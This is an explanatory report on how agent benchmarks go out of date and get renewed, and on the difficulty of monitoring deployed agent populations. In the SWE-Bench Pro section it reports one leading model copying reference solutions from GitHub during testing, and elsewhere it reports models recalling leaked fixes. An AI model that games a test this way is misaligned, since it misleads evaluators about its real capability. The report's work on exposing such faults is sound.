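# Keeping agent benchmarks current and monitoring populations of deployed AI agents

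## What is being measured, and why does it keep moving?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. While a chatbot can describe a railway timetable, an agent can also look up the seats, buy one and write the departure time into a travel plan. Companies sell agents for programming, research, shopping and office work, and anyone who builds, buys or regulates them wants to know how well they work. Evaluators can give agents tasks with known right answers, or watch them work with real users and with each other. Both methods are difficult because the agents, the websites and tools they depend on, the things people ask of them, and the tests themselves change from month to month.

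### One agent and one train

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a user is planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday. The agent has to check which morning high-speed trains have tickets and add them to a travel list in a file called work.md. The example used here adds a step to that task: the agent also books a seat, which matters later because nobody else can then have that seat.

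The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in. The tools here come from two MCP servers, one for trains and one for task lists. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. At the start of a run, the scaffold fetches each server's list of tools, which gives every tool's name, plain-language description and input specification, and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model then writes a call, for example to a tool named get-tickets with two cities and a date. The scaffold passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model as text. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches its step limit.

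The environment is everything those calls reach, including websites, files, services and tools, whether real or simulated. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success, and a grader is the program, person or model that decides whether the agent met the criterion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes what an agent reports from what it achieved. An agent may end its run by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Liu and colleagues use a language model as their grader, which reads the request, the final answer and the record of the run, and gives marks from 1 to 10. Such a grader can handle open-ended work like a travel list, but its marks can vary between readings and need checking against human judgement.

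A benchmark is a collection of tasks, with graders and rules for running them, on which people compare agents. In a dynamic benchmark the maintainers change the tasks or the environments by design, on a schedule or during a run, and scores refer to a release, meaning a dated, fixed version. In a simplified form of the notation that Liu and colleagues use, let π stand for the agent, E for the environment, u for a task and R for the grader. Then

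score = average, over the tasks u, of R(π, E, u).

Each of the four letters can change while the others stay put.

### Four reasons for a changed score

Suppose an agent completes 80% of a set of travel tasks in March and 70% in June. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, describes developers in this position, who see a composite score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed".

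A benchmark score may move because the model changed, since a product name does not guarantee the same model from one week to the next. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same named models every day on about a hundred small questions. In a trial run in late July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but the test is small. With a hundred questions and a score near 80%, chance alone gives a single day's result a standard deviation of up to four percentage points, so some of the daily changes in rank among the top three models could be noise.

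The scaffold can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour, and an instruction to keep answers short. The API that other developers use to call the same models was unaffected. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys many other ways to change an agent without retraining its model, such as rewriting its prompt, training a better search tool or letting it accumulate memories. An agent that accumulates memories changes as it is used, even if its maker doesn't update it.

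The scaffold is part of the agent when it ships with the product, as in Claude Code, but part of the test when evaluators run every model in a scaffold of their own. In that kind of test, a model that fits the scaffold poorly looks weaker than it is.

Small changes in the environment can also lower an agent's score, as Liu and colleagues show using the Model Context Protocol, which allows a server's set of tools to change over time. In the original train task, the agent called get-tickets directly and received all the trains between the two cities. The researchers then had a language model revise the server to imitate how real servers evolve. The revised description of the departure field still allowed a place name, but it also mentioned another tool for finding station codes. The agent used that tool to fetch codes, then searched only one station in each city. Get-tickets still worked and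 there was no error message, but both cities have several stations, so the agent's plan was incomplete and its score fell from perfect to 5.

What users want also changes, partly in response to the agents themselves. In Business Standard's *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (2026), the reporter Ajinkya Kawale describes several weeks with an agent called Instinct, which tracked company filings, ordered food and completed every errand. Kawale then gave it the hardest job available, booking a short-notice "Tatkal" ticket on Indian Railways, for which buyers compete the moment sales open at 10 am. One reporter's habits prove little about users in general, but the mechanism is plausible. If people hand over harder errands as agents improve, the success rate in daily use can stay flat or fall even though the agents are getting better. A fixed benchmark's score does not reflect this shift,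 and its tasks gradually become ones that fewer people need done.

The measuring instrument, meaning the tasks, the grader and the conditions of the run, can also change. Release 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Two of the removed tasks were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the strongest systems. Two others had public solutions, which could lead to contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. The maintainers use version numbers to mark changes like these as requiring fresh runs, because the old and new scores come from different tests.

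A benchmark score can change even when the tasks stay the same. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and varied only the computing resources. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous setting, and often only a few points separate the top entries on public leaderboards. Grading faults can change scores far more. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other problems, the answer key contained 96.124991… and the grader had rejected "96.12". After Anthropic fixed such faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

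Answer keys also change. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test items correctly. The team then let AI systems dispute the key with evidence, had experts rule on each dispute, and scored the systems against the corrected key. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden items was 90.9%. The later key is surely better, but a score against it means little unless the key's version is reported.

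To learn which of the four changed a score, an evaluator has to keep the other three the same. If the March agent, with March's tasks and March's grader, scores ten points lower on June's train server, the environment is responsible. This is often impossible to test, because the provider may have withdrawn the March model and nobody outside the railway can restore its old booking site. The effects also interact. On one statistics task in Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that some models begin by installing a large set of standard libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the effect of a tighter limit depends on the model.

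### From single runs to a population

People study an agent using its traces. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results in one run. A trace of the failed train task would contain the lookup of station codes, the query for two stations and the short list of trains that came back, and a careful reader could quickly find the mistake. Observability is how well someone can infer a system's state from the records it produces. Google Cloud instead uses the word for the methods of gaining that insight, and recommends that operators collect event logs and ongoing measurements, such as delays and error rates, alongside traces.

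Even a full trace may not show whether or where an agent went wrong. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a server's report of a successful request is no evidence that the result is correct, and that an out-of-date memory at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18. The paper also says that the unit of observation for agents is undefined. A single model call is too small, a whole run takes substantial resources to record and study, and a distribution over runs requires many repetitions of the same task, which a live service does not provide.

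An agent population is all the agents active in some setting, whoever built or runs them. For example, all the agents trying to get a seat on Wednesday's morning trains to Shanghai form one population. Collecting traces of single runs is not enough to understand such a population, as Kawale's morning in Mumbai illustrates. According to Instinct's log, the ticketing site turned it away 30 times across 22 browser sessions. The page loaded 11 minutes after sales opened, and Kawale had a ticket after 21. The site blocks roughly 46% of its incoming traffic as suspected machines, and its filter could not distinguish Instinct from a rogue bot. The railway therefore presumably has a record of some suspicious visits, but no sign that they were made for a paying passenger. Instinct's log does not show how many rival agents were trying at the same time.

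Separate ownership is the most obvious obstacle. Records are scattered even inside one organisation. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. When the agents belong to competing companies, nobody is in a position to join the logs. The Model Context Protocol offers limited help because it has no session that links one call to the next. A server that needs such a link has to issue an identifier and rely on the model to send it back. Unless callers log in, a thousand ticket queries may come from a thousand agents or from one agent stuck in a loop.

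Agents also affect each other. When Instinct reached its second-choice train, 12 tickets remained in the class it wanted. If a hundred agents had arrived at that moment, each with a 95% success rate when tested alone, at most 12 would have got a ticket. The population's success rate would be no higher than 12%, even with sound tests and accurate traces. Scarcity is only one such effect. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures inside an agent from failures of coordination, communication or dependence between agents, and observes that a breakdown in joint planning often has no single faulty agent behind it. The paper is mostly about groups of agents designed to work together, whereas strangers' agents meeting on a booking site have no common design to inspect.

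Some agents leave no record that an outsider can read. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer may keep no log. A study of a population can include only cases from the list or log it draws on, which is called its sampling frame. A vendor's log covers that vendor's customers, and a railway's website log covers the people and machines that visit that site. Collecting more traces from the same frame makes an estimate more precise but not more representative. The missing agents probably differ from the recorded ones, since an operator who keeps careful traces is likely to be careful in other ways.

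Pooled records can mislead even when one company holds all of them. The three changes to Claude Code reached different parts of its traffic on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

Keeping benchmarks current and monitoring deployed agents are separate tasks, and each makes up for something the other lacks. A benchmark has an answer key, but it usually tests agents alone, on tasks that may no longer match what people want. Monitoring covers real use but usually has no answer key to grade it by. Both estimate a changing quantity with an instrument that also changes. Benchmark maintainers make at least some of these changes deliberately and can number their releases, but changes in monitoring tools are easier to miss. If a railway's filter recognises 40% of visiting agents one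 year and, after an upgrade, 60% the next, the count rises by half even if the number of visiting agents stays the same.

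## How does an agent benchmark go out of date?

A benchmark can go out of date without anyone editing it. The websites and tools behind its tasks change, its answers end up in training data, agents reach the top of its scale, and people start asking agents to do tasks it doesn't test. Researchers have measured most of these changes at least once, but there is little evidence on what people ask agents to do.

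### Websites and tools change

Mind2Web, from 2023, is a set of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Each task comes with a recorded sequence of actions that completes it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 of these tasks at random and found that 47% of the sample were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. The team then built Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task benchmark, by keeping 167 of the old tasks, rewriting 24, taking 34 from a related set and writing 75 new ones.

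The 47% also includes two kinds of damage. If a shop has removed its gift-card page, nobody can do the task any more. If it has only moved the button, the recorded clicks are useless, but an agent graded on the outcome can still succeed. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a Mind2Web sample expired within one year. At that rate, about 23% would be gone after two years, about half the 47% that Xue and colleagues found. Decay may have sped up, or the two teams may have counted different things as expired.

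Whether a task still works can depend on who is running it. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 280 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because some websites blocked the researchers' network. It also cuts WebVoyager, an older set of tasks on live websites, from 643 tasks to 536, and moves the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years because agents can no longer make bookings for past dates such as December 2023. *WebFovea* (2026), which covers 100 tasks from another live-web benchmark, reports that 16 sites were unreachable. In 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the website or relied on a different definition, so a grader would mark a correct answer wrong.

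Many tools made for programs are no more stable than web pages. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. If servers failed independently, a task that needs three of them would have a 38% chance (0.727³) of being runnable in week 1 and a 14% chance (0.520³) in week 12.

Benchmark makers would start with servers that work. If every server that worked in week 12 had also worked in week 1, 72% of the initially working servers still worked in week 12. If servers failed independently, about 37% of tasks that need three servers would still work too. Failures are probably correlated, since all these servers came from one hosting platform, and that would leave more tasks working than this estimate. The researchers also found the servers by keyword search, so the sample may include many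 that no careful benchmark maker would choose.

Tools change on working servers too. In a separate set of 515 servers with public version histories, Liu and colleagues found that 54.6% of the initial tools had changed by the latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn 22.1%. The histories differ in length, so these figures are not yearly rates. The modified share includes small edits to tool descriptions, but an edit of that kind helped spoil the Beijing–Shanghai travel plan.

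Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found far less breakage. They resent the calls from successful recorded runs to the live servers. Of the 938 classifiable calls, 33% returned the same result, 67% worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, 26% of the 1,258 calls would be broken.

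Kamiński and colleagues started with servers on which an agent had already completed a task, which probably explains much of their disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Their result also varied by subject, with servers for software developers returning identical results 90% of the time and servers for science and health 19%. Legal servers accounted for almost half of all the calls.

When a server's results change, the new results are often correct. A ticket server, for example, should list different trains each week. But if the answer key still contains last week's trains, the grader will fail a correct agent, and no error message will alert the maintainers.

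### Answers leak and graders prove wrong

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the agent's fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each problem, and AI companies came to treat it as a standard measure. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

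The audit of the tests covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the description never gave. In one case the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

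The auditors deliberately chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But they found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was much less room for improvement than the 19 points between that score and 100%.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for leaks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini once reproduced both from the problem's identifier alone.

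Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse, because an agent that remembers the answer can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI reports that exposure to leaked material made success more likely but does not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

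OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of all 731. The auditor judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and had reported the problem to the maintainers but received no reply.

By July, OpenAI agreed, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrawing its recommendation of it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specifies a single space, but the hidden test expects two.

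Meanwhile, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution, no agent could have scored above 70% without cheating. The best score exceeded that limit partly because some of the broken tasks were too lenient, and cheating may also have contributed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of them when access to the site was blocked.

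Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up two thirds of the set, more than double the share OpenAI estimated was broken. However, 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, and those faults may not have affected every grade. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks. Scores have risen since July partly because the models are newer and partly because of the repairs. Of 27 tasks whose instructions the team had corrected, 18 had not been solved by any system tested on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. However, the tasks and their fixes are older than the models, so the models may still be solving some tasks partly from memory.

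Grading faults matter more as agents improve, even if the tests stay the same. Suppose the tests for ten tasks in a hundred reject every correct solution. An agent that scores 50% fails fifty tasks, ten of them because of faulty tests. An agent that scores 85% fails fifteen, and ten of those are still because of faulty tests. Better agents also make the faults easier to find, because some appear only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

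### Scores bunch at the top

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks, only some of which test agents. They took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and divided the gap by the error that a limited number of test questions would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error, and S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the top five clearly differ. S was 0.7 or more, which the team calls high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

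The team also compared the benchmarks on 14 properties, including age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the questions. Age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with saturation. But age alone is weak evidence of saturation. S was high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with hidden test data saturated about as much as public ones, but only four of the 60 had hidden data, which is too few to conclude that hiding it doesn't help.

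The result for size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower S. The team reduced this effect by using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a benchmark with 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, S is 0.96 ("very high") with the square root but 0.44 ("moderate") with the full count. When the team switched to full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order changed little. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

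Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that scoring is often at fault when a benchmark saturates, though the usual response is to build a harder benchmark. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks, looking for two weaknesses in pass-or-fail scoring.

One weakness is that a pass or fail carries little information. In the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents are at most 1.4 points apart, but the researchers' statistical test reliably detects only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. The benchmark's own tests also contain errors, and stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting for these errors reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random. The order of neighbours on that leaderboard is essentially noise, and the remedies are better tests,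 more tasks or repeated runs.

The other weakness is that an agent can't score higher than a pass, however good its solution. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which entrants try to find the best solution they can. The top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups by contest score, but they fell into one group when Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass to any model that matched the median human contestant, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

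Raising the pass mark only moved the problem, as a comparison of 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones shows:

| Scoring rule on ALE-Bench | Groups in earlier top ten | Groups in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The graded score places each result J between a baseline and a strong reference solution:

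score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and an expert has cut that to 25. An agent that gets it down to 50 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores about 2.2. A pass mark of 25 seconds would give the last two agents the same result.

The evidence for graded scoring comes mostly from ALE-Bench. Only five of the eight benchmarks had published graded results. Graded scoring separated the top ten slightly more finely on one other benchmark, AlgoTune, but pass/fail scoring did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

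Many agent tasks also have nothing to grade beyond success. In samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks, Dong and colleagues found no tasks that compare a quantity with a threshold. Graded scoring would mean rewriting those tasks around something measurable. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, they found that 18 of the 89 tasks do make such a comparison. In one, the test times a database query, checks that it is fast enough and discards the time. When they re-ran 13 of these tasks and kept the numbers, models that tied on passes differed widely. On a portfolio calculation that all three tied models passed every time, Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

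The choice of pass mark matters less while agents score far below the maximum. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of everyday digital jobs that graders score in percent, raising the pass mark from 75% to 95% cut the share of passing runs from 53.86% to 7.38%, but the ranking of agents barely changed for pass marks between 75% and 90%. On a benchmark like this, the pass mark mostly affects how high the scores look.

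### People ask for other things

The best measurement of the gap between benchmark tasks and real work covers only one point in time. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sampled tasks from 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks in total, and had a language model match them to a US government catalogue of occupations. Most benchmark effort goes into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most of the work in both fields is digital.

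These figures show a mismatch, but data from a single point in time cannot show whether it is growing. Employment is also a rough guide to what people want from agents. If programmers use agents far more than lawyers do, a benchmark full of programming tasks may match current use fairly well. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) assumes that the mix of work keeps changing, and its makers plan to rebuild the task set every quarter.

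Suppose a benchmark is 80% programming and 20% office work, and an agent succeeds at 90% of the programming tasks and 40% of the office tasks. It scores 80%. If users' requests shift to 30% programming and 70% office work, the agent will succeed only 55% of the time in daily use but still score 80% on the benchmark. The maintainers could give the office tasks more weight, but only if the benchmark has enough of them. If 0.3% of a 1,000-task benchmark were legal work, for example, the legal part of a reweighted score would depend on three tasks.

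### Why one repair can undo another

The most direct way to protect a benchmark from changing websites is to freeze them. Kamiński and colleagues do this by replaying recorded results, so that every model faces the same conditions. But an agent that finds a new route gets an error, because the recording has no reply to its call. Yuan and colleagues instead have AI agents build artificial websites, with pop-ups and delays, which stay the same until someone edits them. The real web keeps changing, however, and the longer a frozen set is public, the more chances its answers have to enter training data.

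Secret tasks are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check them. Both audits of SWE-Bench Pro required access to its tasks and tests. New tasks avoid old leaks, but few people have examined their graders. OpenAI's recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified lasted about five months.

Repairing graders can make a benchmark saturate sooner, as the 99.4% score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows. Dan and colleagues responded with a Hard split of 51 tasks, chosen mainly because several model families had failed them. Scores on the split range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two percentage points, and the split still does not separate the top four systems. Adding tasks from neglected fields has a different drawback. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers favour programming partly because its results are easy to check, so a benchmark with more management and legal work would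 probably have less reliable grades.

Nearly all of these repairs also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards from seven AI companies, which publish these documents with their models. Only about a third of the agent results on a card were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model.

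## How are the tasks of a benchmark renewed?

Most of the work in renewing a benchmark is building an environment in which each task runs and a grader that marks it correctly. Finding ideas for new tasks usually takes little effort. Some maintainers automate the building, others build a whole new release by hand, and others repair only broken tasks. They also take new tasks from different sources, which affects what the scores mean.

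### Collecting tasks from software projects

Task renewal is easiest to automate in open-source software. When people find a bug in a project on GitHub, they can file an issue that describes it, and a developer may respond with a proposed code change, called a pull request. If the pull request includes new tests, an evaluator can combine the issue description, the code before the fix, and the tests into a task like those in SWE-bench Verified.

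*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) automated the whole process. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 projects written mostly in Python. Simple rules, such as requiring new or modified tests and changes to no more than 15 files, left about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's installation files, wrote up to three recipes for installing it, and revised a recipe if the error logs showed that it had failed. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, the system ran the tests before and after the developer's change. It kept a candidate if at least one test failed before, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests, and the benchmark uses 294 of them.

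Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, use an agent to install each project. Working in an isolated copy of an operating system, the agent types commands, reads the errors, and can search the web, continuing until the project's own tests run. A second agent checks the result. Installers normally fetch the newest version of every library, which may not work with code from two years ago, so the team redirected the installer to an index that lists only the versions available on the date of the code. The first release of their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and they planned to add more every month. Zhang and colleagues note that building a comparable set of 1,632 tasks by hand took 68 expert annotators about a year.

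Each of these tasks has a date, so an evaluator can reduce contamination by counting only tasks newer than the model's training data. The evaluator has to do this separately for each model, because an issue from January 2024 was new to every model trained in 2023, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen both the issue and its fix. It can be hard to establish when a model's training data ends, since companies don't always publish the date and may continue training on newer material. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, though using it excludes some uncontaminated tasks. Neither date helps if the agent can look up the fix online during the test, as one leading model did on SWE-Bench Pro.

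Zhang and colleagues found that the same agents scored lower on SWE-bench-Live than on the older SWE-bench, and suggested that models may be overfitted to the old tasks. That is plausible, but the new tasks also come from 93 projects instead of 12 and could be harder. A better test would use tasks from a single collection process and compare a model's scores on tasks filed shortly before its training data ended with its scores on tasks filed shortly after.

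Automatic checks also miss the fault that spoiled many tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They show that the developer's own fix passes the tests, but not that a different correct fix would pass. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to detect such faults by training a language model on the human reviews of SWE-bench tasks, then checking its judgements on 413 examples. Accuracy is easier to interpret next to the score for always guessing the more common answer, which follows from their counts:

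| What the model judged | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tests are fair | 67% | 56% |
| Whether the description is clear | 79% | 80% |
| Whether the task takes over an hour | 81% | 76% |

The judgement of the tests matters most, but it is wrong a third of the time. The labels may help filter a large training set, but they can't replace a human review of 294 benchmark tasks.

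Automatic collection also favours projects that are easy to install and have good tests. Of the 2,609 projects that passed Zhang and colleagues' first filters, 93 appear in the release. Another concern is that Badertdinov and colleagues offer their large set as training material, so a model can be trained on tasks collected by the same process as the benchmark's, even if the benchmark's own tasks are kept out of its training. The method also requires work that leaves a public record with a built-in check, which rules out most office work.

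### Following what people want done

*Claw-Eval-Live* plans quarterly releases of tasks that cover office work and repairs to files and software. It builds each release in five stages.

They start with a dated list of the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public directory of add-ons for agents. In the second stage, they group skills that serve the same goal, work on the same kind of material and need the same kind of tools. They call these groups patterns, and sort the patterns into families. The third stage gives each family a weight. If r_p is the popularity of pattern p, the weight of family f is

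w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns in f) / (sum of r_p over all patterns).

For example, if the only patterns in a finance family are expense reports, with 12% of all popularity, and invoice matching, with 8%, the family's weight is 0.20.

In the fourth stage, the makers outline tasks, writing more outlines for families with higher weights, and turn the outlines into runnable tasks with data, tools and graders. They try these on pilot models and discard tasks that don't run reliably or on which every model scores about the same. This left 157 candidates for the current release. In the fifth stage, an optimisation program selected 105 of them.

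The program starts from a chosen ranking of the top pilot models. For every pair of models in the ranking, a task earns one point if the higher-ranked model scored at least as well on it as the lower-ranked one. The program picks the 105 tasks that together have the most points, including at least one from every family. It excludes tasks that all the pilot models passed or all failed.

This rule can favour models that were already ranked first. Suppose model A was ranked ahead of model B, but they tie on nine candidate tasks, each passing six. The release will include six of the nine tasks, about the same proportion as 105 out of 157.

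| Who passes | Candidates | Points per task | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Only B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 3 |

On the selected tasks, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. If B had been ranked first, the result would be reversed. (A third, weaker model fails the tasks that both A and B pass, so the program is allowed to select them.)

The effect in the real release is probably much smaller, because the release has more models and partial scores, and the condition on families keeps some tasks that the program would otherwise drop. If the pilot ranking reflected large differences between models, few candidates would have contradicted it. But the release can't confirm the ranking used to build it. Publishing the pilot models' scores on all 157 candidates would show how much the selection changed their scores, and choosing tasks with one group of models and ranking a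 different group would avoid most of the problem. Another weakness is that a task on which all the top models score the same earns full points, although it doesn't help separate them.

The final selection also doesn't use the family weights. One task from each of the release's 22 families is enough to meet the condition, so the other 83 tasks could come from any family. The mix of tasks probably still follows demand loosely, because the weights influenced how many candidates each family had.

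*Claw-Eval-Live* treats ClawHub's list as a rough guide to what people currently want, and explicitly not as a measure of how often they use agents for each job. People presumably look for an add-on when an agent can't do something well without one, so jobs that agents already do well could be common in practice but rare on the list.

### Replacing the whole set

In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) plan to publish an entirely new set of 300 tasks with each release of their benchmark, which tests agents that operate computers and phones by looking at the screen. The first release, v1, has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with a phone.

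Thirty graduate students built v1 in two months. Writing the tasks took about 2,400 hours and double-checking them another 400, which comes to a little over nine hours per task. A second person reviewed each task for ambiguity. The team also checked that the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected examples of failed attempts.

Part of this work carries over to later releases. The team built 18 imitation applications, including a bank, a shop and a travel site, and 180 of the 300 tasks use them. Like tasks on other artificial websites, these won't break when a real site changes, but they also don't test whether an agent can handle the change.

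Shen and colleagues want each release to be harder than the last, with longer tasks, more applications and more information to keep track of. But tasks that are harder for people are not necessarily harder for agents. People find the Linux and iPhone tasks in v1 about equally hard, completing 74.6% and 75.2% of them, but the best agent on Linux completes 95.8% and the best on the iPhone completes 41.7%. Longer Linux tasks might therefore still be easy for agents. The team could find out by testing agents on the draft tasks, but selecting tasks by the results would raise the same problem of favouring some models over others.

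These results also show a disadvantage of replacing everything at once. The best agent fails only two of the 48 Linux tasks, so that part of the benchmark is nearly saturated, while the iPhone part could remain useful for longer. Because v2 will be harder by design, a lower score on it will not mean that agents have got worse. Much smaller updates can also change what a score measures. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its task suite in January, it considered the improvement "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

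Some benchmarks add tasks continuously instead. LiveCodeBench, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, takes new problems from programming contests as they appear. The contest organisers write the problems anyway, so adding them takes the benchmark's makers little work. An evaluator can limit each model's test to problems published after its training, but then models trained at different times are tested on different problems. Few other kinds of work have regular public contests, and contest problems are much smaller than changes to a real software project.

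### Repairing tasks on the live web

If a benchmark uses real websites, its maintainers can keep the tasks that still work and repair or replace the rest. Good design makes these repairs and replacements less frequent. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that research questions on the live web and cite their sources. One task is to find furniture that meets a list of requirements. The shop's products and prices change, so there is no permanent answer key. A grading program extracts each claim from the agent's answer and checks it against a saved copy of the page that the agent cited. In a check of 720 such judgements, the program made seven errors. The benchmark still excludes questions whose answers change too quickly, such as exchange rates.

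*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The team tries to choose topics that many websites cover and facts that don't change. Even so, 20 tasks rely on reference data taken from websites, and the team keeps a list of 23 web addresses to watch. They have committed to checking these by hand at regular intervals and will switch to automatic checks once those prove accurate.

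Both teams promise to update a task, or replace it with one of similar complexity, if changes to the web make it much easier, much harder or impossible. Gill and colleagues will also record every change as a new version and archive the old one.

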